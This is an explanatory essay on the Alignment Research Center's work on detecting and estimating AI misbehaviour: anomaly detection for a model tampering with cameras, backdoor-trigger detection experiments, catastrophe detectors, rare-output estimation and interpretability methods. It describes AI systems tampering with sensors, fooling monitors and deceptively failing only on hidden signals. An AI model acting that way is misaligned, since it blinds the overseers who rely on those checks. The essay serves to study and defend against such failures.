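He considers discrimination more basic. Even if developers had perfect labels for every situation, including those too complicated for any person to judge, they might still be unable to train a reporter, a network that predicts from the model's internal activity whether people are really safe. If discrimination is intractable, this training fails because no feasible search finds a reporter that works. Talk of eliciting the model's knowledge would then be misleading, because the model would correctly predict the results of tampering but, in an important sense, would not "know" that it was tampering.

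Christiano had no strong argument that either conjecture holds in the worst case, and no compelling counterexample. He decided to focus on discrimination because he thought an argument for it would more likely than not suggest a similar one for explanation. He also stated both conjectures more generally, for any two clearly different mechanisms behind the same behaviour.

### A test that 561 passes

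His best candidate for a counterexample, from ARC's follow-up essay *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, involves prime numbers. Fermat's test checks whether a number n is likely to be prime without looking for its factors. We choose a whole number a below n, calculate a^n, and pass n if dividing the result by n leaves a remainder of a. Repeated squaring makes this quick even when n has hundreds of digits.

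Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail. Of the 171 numbers below 1,000 that pass with a = 2, only 341, 561 and 645 are not prime, according to *Primes — Probably*. The numbers 341 and 645 fail with a = 3, but 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every a.

The arithmetic for a = 2 shows why. Dividing 2^2 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, and so does dividing 2^10 by 11 or 2^16 by 17. Since 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, dividing 2^560 by any of the three primes leaves 1, so dividing it by their product, 561, also leaves 1. Doubling gives a remainder of 2 for 2^561, so 561 passes.

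Composite numbers that pass the test for every a are called Carmichael numbers. A number n passes for every a exactly when no prime divides it twice and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime meets this condition trivially because its only prime factor is itself, whereas a Carmichael number meets it because several divisibility facts happen to hold at once. Repeating the test is enough to detect other composite numbers. Schaeffer, in *Primality Testing*, considers a nearly identical test, which such a number fails for at least half of the possible choices of a, so its chance of passing 20 random trials is less than one in a million.

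The Miller–Rabin test separates primes from Carmichael numbers by looking at intermediate results. It starts from the exponent n − 1 and halves it repeatedly. For 561 and a = 2, the remainders are:

| Power of 2 | Remainder after dividing by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2^560 | 1 |
| 2^280 | 1 |
| 2^140 | 67 |
| 2^70 | 166 |
| 2^35 | 263 |

Each number in the table is the remainder when the square of the number below it is divided by 561. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. But 67² is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 can't be prime. We can also use 67 to factor 561, because 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561, and 561 shares the factor 33 with 66 and 17 with 68. For any odd composite number, at least three quarters of the possible choices of a show that it is composite in this way.

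In the analogy with cameras, passing Fermat's test corresponds to footage that looks good, a prime corresponds to a person who is safe, and a Carmichael number corresponds to tampering. Suppose someone searches for a multiple of 3 greater than 3 that passes the test for every a. No prime qualifies, so the search returns the Carmichael number 561. Similarly, a planner could end up tampering with the cameras if its other requirements ruled out most honest plans.

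A reader objected that this would be a failure of capability, since a system that has never seen a Carmichael number can't be expected to recognise one. Christiano replied that the system could exploit one without recognising it, by running Fermat's test on many candidates and choosing one that passes. He isn't worried about forms of tampering that the system can't predict, because it couldn't deliberately choose them.

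### Deriving the better test

The Miller–Rabin test is a discriminator, so primes don't refute the claim that discriminators exist. But mathematicians discovered it by studying numbers, and nobody will have studied the inner workings of a new network that way. Christiano's question is whether a program could have derived Miller–Rabin mechanically from Fermat's test and an explanation of why numbers often pass it.

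The usual explanation for the pass rate is that about 1 in 230 numbers with 100 digits is prime, and primes always pass. Every argument Christiano knows for the pass rate first establishes how common primes are. In that sense, most numbers that pass do so because they are prime. He wanted a program that takes a model, an explanation of its behaviour and some advice, and returns a discriminator. The advice has to be shorter than the model and the explanation combined. Otherwise, finding the advice might be harder than finding the model was, and training could produce a model whose discriminator would take too much computation to find.

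Christiano was most hopeful about a randomised version of the AKS test, which replaces the number a in Fermat's test with a + X, where X is a variable. If n is prime, (a + X)^n equals a + X^n once we ignore multiples of n. For example, (1 + X)^3 is 1 + 3X + 3X² + X³, and ignoring multiples of 3 leaves 1 + X³. With n = 4, the expansion contains 6X², which is not a multiple of 4, so 4 fails the test. To keep the calculation short for large n, the test treats X^r as 1 for some small number r. He thought a short instruction, such as "randomise these parts", might turn Fermat's test into something like this.

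That would be encouraging but not decisive, because gradient descent might still find Fermat's test more easily than the instruction. It would also be remarkable, because mathematicians knew Fermat's test for centuries before they had a reliable version in the 1970s, and the program would have to make the same improvement without using any facts about numbers. Christiano chose this example because it looked the most hopeless, so success would have made him meaningfully more optimistic about the whole conjecture.

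One could also defend the conjecture by showing that primes and Carmichael numbers pass by the same mechanism. The divisibility condition covers both, so one could call it the single reason that a number always passes. Christiano considered this possibility, but it would help only with a definition of "mechanism" under which tampering still counts as a different one. That definition would have to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, anyone could defend the conjecture by declaring that two mechanisms nobody can tell apart were really one.

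### Other possible counterexamples

Christiano looked at several other computations that can give the same output for different reasons.

Suppose a Game of Life grid of 10,000 × 10,000 cells starts with a random square of 1,000 × 1,000 cells in the middle. The output is 1 if any cell on the right-hand edge is alive at any point in the first million steps. When the output is 1, it is usually because a glider reached the edge, but occasionally because a larger moving pattern did. A program can tell the two cases apart by examining the grid.

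Another case is the determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (p, q) and (r, s), which is ps − qr. It is zero for the rows (0, 0) and (1, 2), and stays zero whatever non-zero numbers replace the 1 and the 2. It is also zero for the rows (2, 4) and (1, 2), but only because 2 × 2 happens to equal 4 × 1. To tell a structural zero from a chance cancellation, we can replace the non-zero entries with random numbers and recalculate the determinant. This method also works for large matrices that are mostly zeros, and is a successful example of "randomise these parts".

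Obfuscation can hide which of two conditions made a program output 1. A discriminator still exists, because someone with the secret key can recover the original program and check both conditions. This discriminator is at most as long as the obfuscated program, which has to contain the key in some form. But it may be infeasible to find the discriminator from the obfuscated program alone. The attacker's secret key plays the same role in the formal game of triggers and defenders.

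Christiano knew of an efficient way to tell two mechanisms apart in every case where he saw that they were clearly distinct. He still thought there was only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out tampering. He had never seen anything like this claim, which would have consequences for number theory, physics and neural networks. Failing to find a counterexample is also weak evidence for it when nobody can say exactly what would count as one.

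### What failure would mean

If nobody can tell two mechanisms apart efficiently, mechanistic anomaly detection alone can't solve the camera problem. ARC's essay argues that many other approaches would have trouble too:

- A training method that rewards honest reports would fail because gradient descent could not find a network that makes them, however large the reward.
- Interpretability would not help, because no amount of understanding gives researchers an efficient way to recognise tampering if none exists.
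- In debate, AI systems argue opposing positions in front of a human judge. This fails if the best plans come from an opaque predictor that neither side can interpret. The result might be a weaker system instead of a dangerous one, but developers who used the opaque predictor would then have an advantage.
- In recursive reward modelling, people use AI assistants to evaluate other AI systems. It could still succeed if people and their assistants can protect the sensors from attackers that have better predictors.

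These claims are about methods that must keep working however capable AI becomes. Christiano thinks developers might be able to manage the problem for a long time, possibly even with fairly superhuman systems. He also lists fallback plans that rely on special features of tampering, such as how hard it is to fool many sensors at once.

A good predictor of the physical world may not resemble Fermat's test. The test never represents a number's factors, whereas a predictor that simulates events one after another would have to represent the tampering. A reader made roughly this argument and concluded that the dangerous predictor would have to be a strange tangle of specialised shortcuts. Christiano agreed that such a predictor would be bizarre and thought researchers should be able to rule it out somehow. He warned against dismissing the problem on the grounds that a system isn't misaligned if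 it doesn't "know" it is tampering, since people would lose control either way.

### Experiments on trained models

Christiano's 2022 essay for the Alignment Research Center proposed several experiments that don't depend on settling any of this. In the simplest, researchers train a network to behave normally on clean data and to give an extreme output on inputs that contain a hidden trigger. A detector receives the network and one input that produces an extreme output, and must decide whether the trigger caused it. Christiano expected this to be much easier than finding a trigger without an example of it.

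He also suggested using distinctions that language models learn without special training. A model might give a character in a story a wrong answer because it lacks the right one, or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it. In a toy version of the camera case, two sensors sit 50 cells apart on a diagonal in the Game of Life. A glider takes 200 steps to pass from one to the other, but two separate gliders could set them off with the same timing. A detector given only examples of single gliders should flag the two-glider case.

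Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors on language models that follow different rules in different contexts. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI lab, introduced such models in 2023, training them to answer questions correctly when one name appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when another does. Johnston and colleagues wanted to flag departures from expected behaviour without assuming what triggers them, so they trained detectors to flag examples that differed substantially from those in a training environment. They tried many ways of describing a model's processing and scoring how unusual it was. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous examples well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. The researchers concluded that such methods may be useful in low-stakes settings, but that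 both detection and evaluation probably have to improve before anyone relies on them in high-stakes ones.

These detectors look for statistical differences and don't need a heuristic argument for why the model behaves as it does. Their uneven results are therefore weak evidence about whether ARC's method would work, but they do show that the available substitutes are far from reliable enough for a safety alarm. Suppose a detector caught every act of tampering and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless plans. If one plan in a million involved tampering, there would be about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

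### ARC's position in 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has neither proved nor refuted the discrimination conjecture. In 2025 it reorganised its work around outperforming sampling, a goal it considers more concrete than its earlier ones and more directly tied to useful applications. In a 2026 account for ARC, Mike Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the agenda. He thinks it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by unintended means. But he writes that the idea has neither a well-defined conjecture nor any serious evidence behind it. He can't begin to say how it would work and doesn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC can either, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

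Christiano still believes explanations will help developers define training goals in terms of what causes their observations. In *Returning to ARC*, he says ARC has not spent much time on this recently because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. But he accepts that ARC will eventually have to return to the causes behind the evidence, because estimating what an investigation would find doesn't help against a system that could fool any investigation.

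## Predicting behaviour from weights: results so far

ARC now works mainly on predicting averages, because explaining individual outputs has proved hard even to define. It wants a program that calculates from a network's weights how often the network will do something bad. Such programs exist for random networks and for a few trained networks with a handful of parameters.

### Training against a catastrophe detector

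In its 2025 essay on outperforming sampling, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) starts from a simple safety plan. Developers build a catastrophe detector, C, that labels each output of a model M as catastrophic (1) or not (0). The detector might be a group of language models that carefully investigate whether M did anything suspicious. The average of C(M(x)) over inputs x from a distribution D is the probability of a catastrophe. The developers adjust D to maximize this probability while training M to minimize it.

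ARC sees two main problems with this plan. A model smarter than the detector could fool it, and if catastrophes are rare, estimating their probability by sampling takes far too long. The work on estimation addresses only the second problem.

In ARC's example of a catastrophe that requires three independent one-in-a-million conditions, knowing this structure cuts the number of runs needed to estimate the catastrophe's probability from about 10^18 to three million. At a million runs per second, that is three seconds instead of roughly 32,000 years. Gradient descent can't reduce the risk using a sample that contains no catastrophes, but it can use separate estimates of each condition's probability, because halving any one of them halves the probability of a catastrophe.

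This shortcut works only if it gets the structure right. If the second and third conditions held whenever the first did, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate.

### Rare outputs of small language models

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested methods for low probability estimation on real language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They took small transformers and precisely defined input distributions, and tried to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next word when that word was too rare to turn up in ordinary samples. They compared two kinds of method:

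- **Importance sampling** searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects for having favoured them. If the search makes an input 1,000 times as common as it is in the original distribution, each hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit.
- **Activation extrapolation** runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the scores it gives to possible next words, and calculates from this distribution how often the rare word would win.

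Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which may be impossible if a deceptive model fails only when it receives a signal that its developers can't produce. Activation extrapolation doesn't need such an input, but it assumes that the scores keep the same pattern far beyond the range of the sample. Neither method deduces its answer from the weights alone.

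David Matolcsi objects that the error in an approximate explanation would hide very small probabilities. Suppose an explanation accounts for a network's average output to within 0.01%, and a hidden mechanism causes a catastrophe on one input in a billion. The explanation's error is then 100,000 times as large as the probability of catastrophe, so the explanation could omit the mechanism and still seem very accurate.

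The example with three conditions suggests a partial answer. The estimator multiplies three probabilities that it can estimate well, so a 1% error in each leads to an error of about 3% in the result. The plan also adjusts the input distribution to make catastrophes more common, and some of them could then be likely enough to distinguish from estimation error. Both answers require the estimator to account for the mechanism, but a search that rewards explanations for accuracy on typical inputs would give almost no reward for including it.

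### Cumulant propagation

ARC's main method for estimating a network's average output is cumulant propagation. Its simplest case is a single ReLU unit whose input x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The unit outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, which can be calculated without running the unit. Estimating the average by running the unit on 100 random inputs gives a typical error of 0.058, and reducing that error to 0.001 would take about 340,000 inputs.

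In a larger network, each unit receives a weighted sum of earlier units' outputs, which no longer follow a bell curve. Cumulants are numbers that describe such distributions. The first cumulant is the mean, and the second is the variance or, for two quantities, their covariance, which measures whether they tend to rise and fall together. Third and higher cumulants describe lopsidedness, heavy or light tails, and connections among three or more quantities. These higher cumulants are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

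The algorithm goes through the network one layer at a time:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs. If these are independent and follow the standard bell curve, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. At each table of weights, it calculates the cumulants of the weighted sums. This step introduces no new error.
3. At each nonlinear step, it approximates the activation function by a series of polynomials and uses them to calculate new cumulants. It keeps cumulants only up to some order K and drops the rest.
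4. It repeats this for every layer and returns the mean of the output.

A small example shows the effect of dropping cumulants. Suppose we subtract the output of one ReLU unit from that of another, where the two have independent inputs, and pass the difference through a third ReLU. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.68. Treating it as a bell curve gives an average final output of 0.329, but the true average is 0.282. The third cumulant of the difference is zero, but including the fourth improves the estimate to 0.313.

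Two units are too few for a bell curve to be a good approximation. If we subtract the total of 128 units from the total of another 128, and rescale the result to the same variance, the bell-curve estimate is off by only about 0.0001. The method works best on wide networks because sums of many unrelated quantities come close to a bell curve.

Higher orders require more computation because the algorithm has to track connections among larger groups of neurons. A layer of 256 neurons has about 33,000 pairs and 2.8 million triples. The method is a heuristic argument because it drops the higher orders and presumes that no further connections matter.

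### Intersections of random half-spaces

The first problem ARC tackled in this framework doesn't involve a neural network. Given k random half-spaces in n dimensions, the task is to estimate the probability that a random point lies in all of them. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which here passes through the origin.

Each half-space contains half of all points, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 1/2^k for the fraction of points in all k half-spaces. But the actual overlap depends on the directions the half-spaces face. In two dimensions, two half-spaces facing at right angles to each other share a quarter of the plane, which matches the estimate, but two facing 60 degrees apart share a third.

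ARC's algorithm builds a polynomial that approximates a function equal to 1 inside all the half-spaces and 0 elsewhere. It starts with the constant 1 and adds one half-space at a time, replacing the result at each step with the closest polynomial of low degree. It then calculates the final polynomial's average exactly. The maximum degree is the largest d for which n^d, where n is the number of dimensions, is no more than the number of samples a sampler could draw within the compute budget. With 100 dimensions and 10,000 samples, d is 2.

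The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported in 2025 that this algorithm is competitive with sampling, in theory and in practice, on average over random half-spaces. It also reported that the same approach solved two related problems, estimating how often a random logic formula is true and estimating the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. ARC had no general solution for half-spaces drawn from an arbitrary bell-curve distribution or chosen by a learning algorithm. It announced these results before publishing the algorithm or the proofs, so at that point they were only claims.

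### Random networks with many layers

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves the result for random networks. (This is Wilson Wu, not Gabriel Wu.) It studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and inputs that follow a bell curve. Averaged over all possible weights, the output is zero, because each final-layer weight is as likely to be negative as positive. But each network has its own average output over the inputs, which the algorithm has to estimate from the network's weights.

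For a network with n neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to achieve a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm matches this. A second version stores the cumulants more compactly and needs only n/ε², which is n times faster. The theorems have several conditions:

- The number of layers stays fixed as the width grows.
- The activation functions are polynomials, which excludes ReLU.
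- The squared error is an average over random networks, so the algorithm may do badly on unusual ones.
- The faster version requires a squared error of at most about 1/n², which is the accuracy that sampling would reach with about n² runs.

The experiments used ReLU anyway. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Wu and colleagues have released their code, so others can check these figures.

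Two further experiments are relevant to the catastrophe-detector plan. In the first, the researchers estimated the probabilities of rare outputs, and their method's advantage over sampling grew as the true probability fell. In the second, they trained a network to imitate a random network of a different width by lowering an estimated loss instead of a sampled one. This is a proof of concept for training a model against an estimate.

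The first of these results is encouraging, but random networks are a favourable case for predicting rare outputs. If an output nearly follows a bell curve, its mean and variance largely determine how often it takes extreme values. Even then, small errors matter. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the output exceeds 6 about once in a billion inputs, but if the standard deviation is really 1.05, this happens more than five times as often. A trained network could also contain a mechanism that produces a rare output without noticeably affecting the mean or variance, which is the case Matolcsi's objection addresses.

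The method is known to work less well on deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with L hidden layers, the ratio of the method's squared error to sampling's variance is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. If they are right and K is 3, this ratio could be 512 times as large for a network with eight times as many hidden layers and the same n.

### Two-layer networks with a trained second layer

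Random weights contain no learned structure, so none of the estimators above needs advice. For its first serious attempt at a trained network, ARC used one with a single, very wide hidden layer. The first table of weights is random, and gradient descent trains only the second.

The Alignment Research Center does not expect cumulant propagation to work on trained networks. In a random network the low-order cumulants are usually the largest, so dropping the others causes little error, but training can produce weights for which a high-order cumulant matters most. For example, let a and b be independent coin flips, each worth 1 or −1, and let c be their product. Any two of the three are independent, but the product of all three is always 1. A method that tracks only means and covariances would estimate the average of that product as 0. If a trained layer had learned to detect this relationship,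 the estimate would miss what the network does.

ARC's alternative treats everything before the final activation function as one large polynomial in the inputs. The polynomial's coefficients go into tables, and an exact formula expresses the cumulants of the result as an infinite sum over combinations of those tables. The remaining tasks are to find the tables and add up the sum.

ARC found that the advice can hold all the tables the estimator needs, as long as the compute budget allows a sampler fewer runs than there are hidden neurons. ARC also believes that a program could learn these tables alongside gradient descent. This would be a small instance of train-and-explain, because the learned advice would describe something training has built.

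As of 2025, ARC had not finished the second task. Brute force can approximate the sum fast enough if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. For layers that are large but not enormous, ARC needed a more efficient way to combine the tables and to recognise which combinations are too small to matter. The finished algorithm was likely to be complicated, so ARC was also unsure whether it would beat sampling in practice.

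### AlgZoo: trained networks with a few hundred parameters

To test its ideas on networks trained in the ordinary way, which changes every layer, ARC released a collection of very small ones, described in its *AlgZoo*. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple algorithmic tasks from four families. ARC has spent by far the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

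These are recurrent networks, which read the numbers one at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons after each, using the same weights every time. ARC has studied three of them closely.

| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | complete, and far cheaper than sampling |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less complete, and roughly matches sampling |
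| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | partial, with no competitive estimate |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. While analysing the 10-parameter network, ARC worked out how to set its weights by hand so that it is always right. Given 3 and then 5, the two neurons of the hand-built network hold 3 and 0 after the first number, and 2 and 0 after the second. The first neuron now holds how much the second number exceeds the first, and the other neuron would hold the difference if the first number were larger. The output therefore indicates the position of the smaller number, 3.

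The trained network works in much the same way, but when the two numbers are nearly equal, it may give one of them about one part in 2,000 too much weight. It therefore errs only on a narrow set of near-ties, about 1 in 13,000 inputs. ARC derived this figure from the weights with a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The figure is very close to the measured error rate.

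ARC also has a stricter test of understanding, called surprise accounting. It measures, in bits, how unlikely the facts used in an explanation were before anyone checked them, then adds any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy. An explanation is complete if the total is no larger than the bits of optimisation used to select the network. For the 10-parameter network the total is about 40 bits, of which 22 come from two pairs of weightings that agree to within one part in about 2,000. ARC thinks training plausibly had to supply that many bits.

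This analysis checked each region of possible inputs separately. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the calculation, so the method is infeasible for the 432-parameter network. ARC instead looked for meaningful quantities in that network's hidden neurons. One neuron approximately holds the maximum of the numbers before the most recent one, or zero if none of them is positive. Another holds the amount by which the most recent number raises that maximum. Three more combine the most recent number with the maximum of a list that may be missing one number.

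Such "leave-one-out" maximums are useful for the task because leaving a number out changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy.

This accounts for only 5 of the trained network's 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 are densely connected, and ARC has not matched them to parts of the hand-built network. It has also ignored the errors in its approximations, which grow as the neurons become more complicated. ARC therefore can't derive the 95.3% from the weights as efficiently as sampling can.

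Sampling is hard to beat here because one run of the network takes only about 3,000 multiplications. A computer can do 1,000 runs almost instantly, which typically gives an estimate within 0.7 percentage points of the truth. ARC has challenged other researchers to match sampling's performance. Since an estimate for one network could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered versions.

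In the August 2026 discussion below *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo networks "would be a huge milestone". A reader replied that he had already explained the 432-parameter network exactly. According to a summary that he had a language model write, his tool calculates an accuracy of 0.953019, identical to the sampled figure. The code is in a private repository, so the claim is unverified. The exact match is also a reason for caution, because a sample of a million runs would typically be off by about 0.0002, and an independent calculation would be unlikely to match it to six decimal places. Both figures may come from the same set of runs, in which case the tool has described the network's errors on that set without predicting how common they are.

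### The white-box estimation challenge

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts programming competitions, opened a public contest to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the final layer within a fixed computing budget. AIcrowd ranks the programs by squared error, with a bonus for using less than the full budget.

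Contestants may use any method, including sampling. ARC wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. It also encouraged contestants to use language models, partly to see how much progress the models can make on a problem with a clear score.

The first main phase used networks with 256 neurons per layer and 32 layers, eight times as deep as the example in the paper by Wu and colleagues. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, by the contestant skye_nygaard (2026), describes one such entry. It runs every network on the same fixed set of inputs, spaced so that averaging any polynomial of degree five or less over them gives the exact answer. Its reported score on the public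 test networks was 4.2 times better than the sampling reference. The program uses the weights to run the network efficiently but provides no explanation of them.

Months of open competition, with prizes and help from language models, did not put cumulant methods ahead on deep, fairly narrow networks. ARC's expectation could still be right, because it was about the best algorithms that could exist.

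For the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to 1,024 neurons per layer and 16 layers. AIcrowd says the aim was to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The change lowers the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, which is the ratio in the four-layer example where ARC's algorithms beat sampling. This should help a great deal if the conjecture about depth is right. A win for cumulant propagation in this phase would therefore confirm that it works on wide networks, but would provide little evidence that it works on deep ones.

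The second phase accepts entries until 17 October 2026, and according to a contestant's post, the organisers will announce the winners on 15 November. When the second phase opened, the organisers were still re-running the first-phase entries on private test networks, so the final first-phase ranking was not yet known.

### The distance to a trained language model

The proven results concern untrained networks with millions of parameters. The trained networks that have been explained have at most 32 parameters, whereas a large language model has learned far more and has hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

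Learned structure is the greatest obstacle to applying cumulant propagation to language models. Training can create exactly the high-order connections that the method drops, and nobody has shown how to supply them as advice for a network with more than one trained layer. The amount of computation is also a serious problem. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, and that many quantities form about 300 billion triples. Its shape may be less of an obstacle, because it has 96 layers and so its ratio of depth to width is 1/128, lower than in the contest's second phase.

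ARC hopes to build good estimators for networks with random initial weights first, then work out how to adapt them after each step of training. This order is sensible because every trained network starts out random. But a network changes a great deal between the first step and the last, and difficulties already appear with the 432-parameter network.

Language models also reuse their weights. A model runs once for each new word, taking its own earlier words as input, so a relatively small set of weights can carry out a very long computation. The Alignment Research Center expects even random networks that reuse their weights to be much harder to predict than plain layered ones, because interesting structure can arise in them by chance. In 2025 it listed finding an estimator for random recurrent networks as an open problem, and it thinks a solution might be major progress towards the whole matching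 sampling principle.

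## Automated interpretability of language models

ARC wants explanations that a program can calculate with, whether or not anyone can read them. Most researchers who automate explanation want explanations that people can read, and they accept that these will cover only part of what a network does. They have already applied their methods to commercial language models, which are far beyond what ARC's estimators can handle. But each method is a search guided by a score, so its results depend on what it searches for and how it scores what it finds.

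### Descriptions of single neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, searched for sentences. They used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in a version of GPT-2, in three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives passages of text, along with the neuron's activation (the number it produces) at each word, and writes a short description of what makes the neuron active.
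2. A language model receives only this description and predicts the neuron's activation at each word of some text.
3. A program compares the predicted activations with the real ones. A perfect match scores 1.

According to OpenAI's post "Language models can explain neurons in language models", just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, received a description that scored at least 0.8, and most of these neurons were not very interesting. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and when GPT-4 thought of counterexamples and revised its first attempt, but GPT-4 still did worse than people.

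A high score shows that the description predicts when a neuron is active, but not what the neuron does to the rest of the network. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops could signal that the next word needs a capital letter or could help to count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied two stricter tests to the GPT-4 descriptions. In the first, a neuron had to be active on every text that mentions the concept in its description and on no others. In the second, the neuron had to play a causal part in how the model handles that concept. Even for the most confident descriptions, error rates were high and the neurons had little or no causal effect.

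### Removing parts of the network

Also in 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search for network circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe Conmy's method as an iterative algorithm that prunes connections between large units, such as whole attention heads (the attention mechanisms that work side by side in a layer), while trying to keep the loss on a chosen task low. Because finding the smallest sufficient circuit is intractable in the worst case, algorithms of this kind look for a small circuit that is not necessarily the smallest.

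Researchers test a circuit by ablation, which means switching components off, usually by fixing each one at its average value or giving it the value it has on a different prompt. Switching off everything outside the circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient to produce the behaviour. If switching off the circuit alone ruins the network's performance, the circuit is also necessary.

The best-known task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers had already found a circuit of 18 attention heads for this task by hand in the smallest version of GPT-2. Some heads detect the repeated name, others suppress attention to it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

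*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each of many differently worded prompts of this kind, in three language models. The circuit changed systematically with the structure of the prompt, so there was no single circuit for the task. A circuit that passes ablation tests on average may therefore poorly describe what the model does on a particular prompt.

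### Feature dictionaries and attribution graphs

Neurons are hard to describe partly because many respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, known as superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to separate these concepts by training a second network, called a sparse dictionary. It has a very large number of units, or features, but only a few are active at a time. Many features correspond to concepts people recognise.

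Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained dictionaries at Anthropic to take the place of a language model's multilayer perceptrons. Training lowers the sum of ‖ŷ − y‖² over all layers, where y is the real output of a layer's perceptron and ŷ is the dictionary's reconstruction, plus a penalty for having many strongly active features. The largest dictionaries gave these results:

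| Model | Features in the dictionary | Average number active per word | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An experimental 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the perceptrons in the 18-layer model with the dictionary, the most likely next word stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, they used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

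To study a single prompt, researchers add the reconstruction errors back in as "error nodes" and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The combined system then gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the error nodes make up the difference. A program builds an attribution graph by calculating how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. It then prunes the graph, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers a measure of the graph's completeness by about 20%.

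*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used such graphs to investigate Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated features for California instead, it answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

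The team found the graphs satisfying on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in these cases their account covers only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The published examples are successes they selected.

The method often fails because it doesn't explain attention. When Haiku is asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B". According to the graph, this is because a feature for text that follows "(B)" is active on the correct answer. The graph doesn't show how the model worked out that 1945 was correct, because that happens in the attention patterns, which the method copies without explaining. Researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the work, with results published on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

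### Models that describe activations

With a dictionary, people have to work out what each feature means. Some researchers instead train a language model to read another model's activations and describe them in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained such models to answer any question about a set of activations. The oracle receives the activations in place of some of the words in its prompt, followed by a question such as "What is this model's conversational style?" Training uses the usual language-model loss on the correct answer. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) extends the method to models that generate images.

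Oracles can learn only from questions whose answers the researchers know, so they have the same weakness as the truthful reporter in the camera example. They can also fail in other ways. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied models that had learned to use a secret word without revealing it. Training an oracle on these models' activations could make it unable to detect particular concepts, even though one might expect such training to improve its reading. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence doesn't reflect the uncertainty in its own activations.

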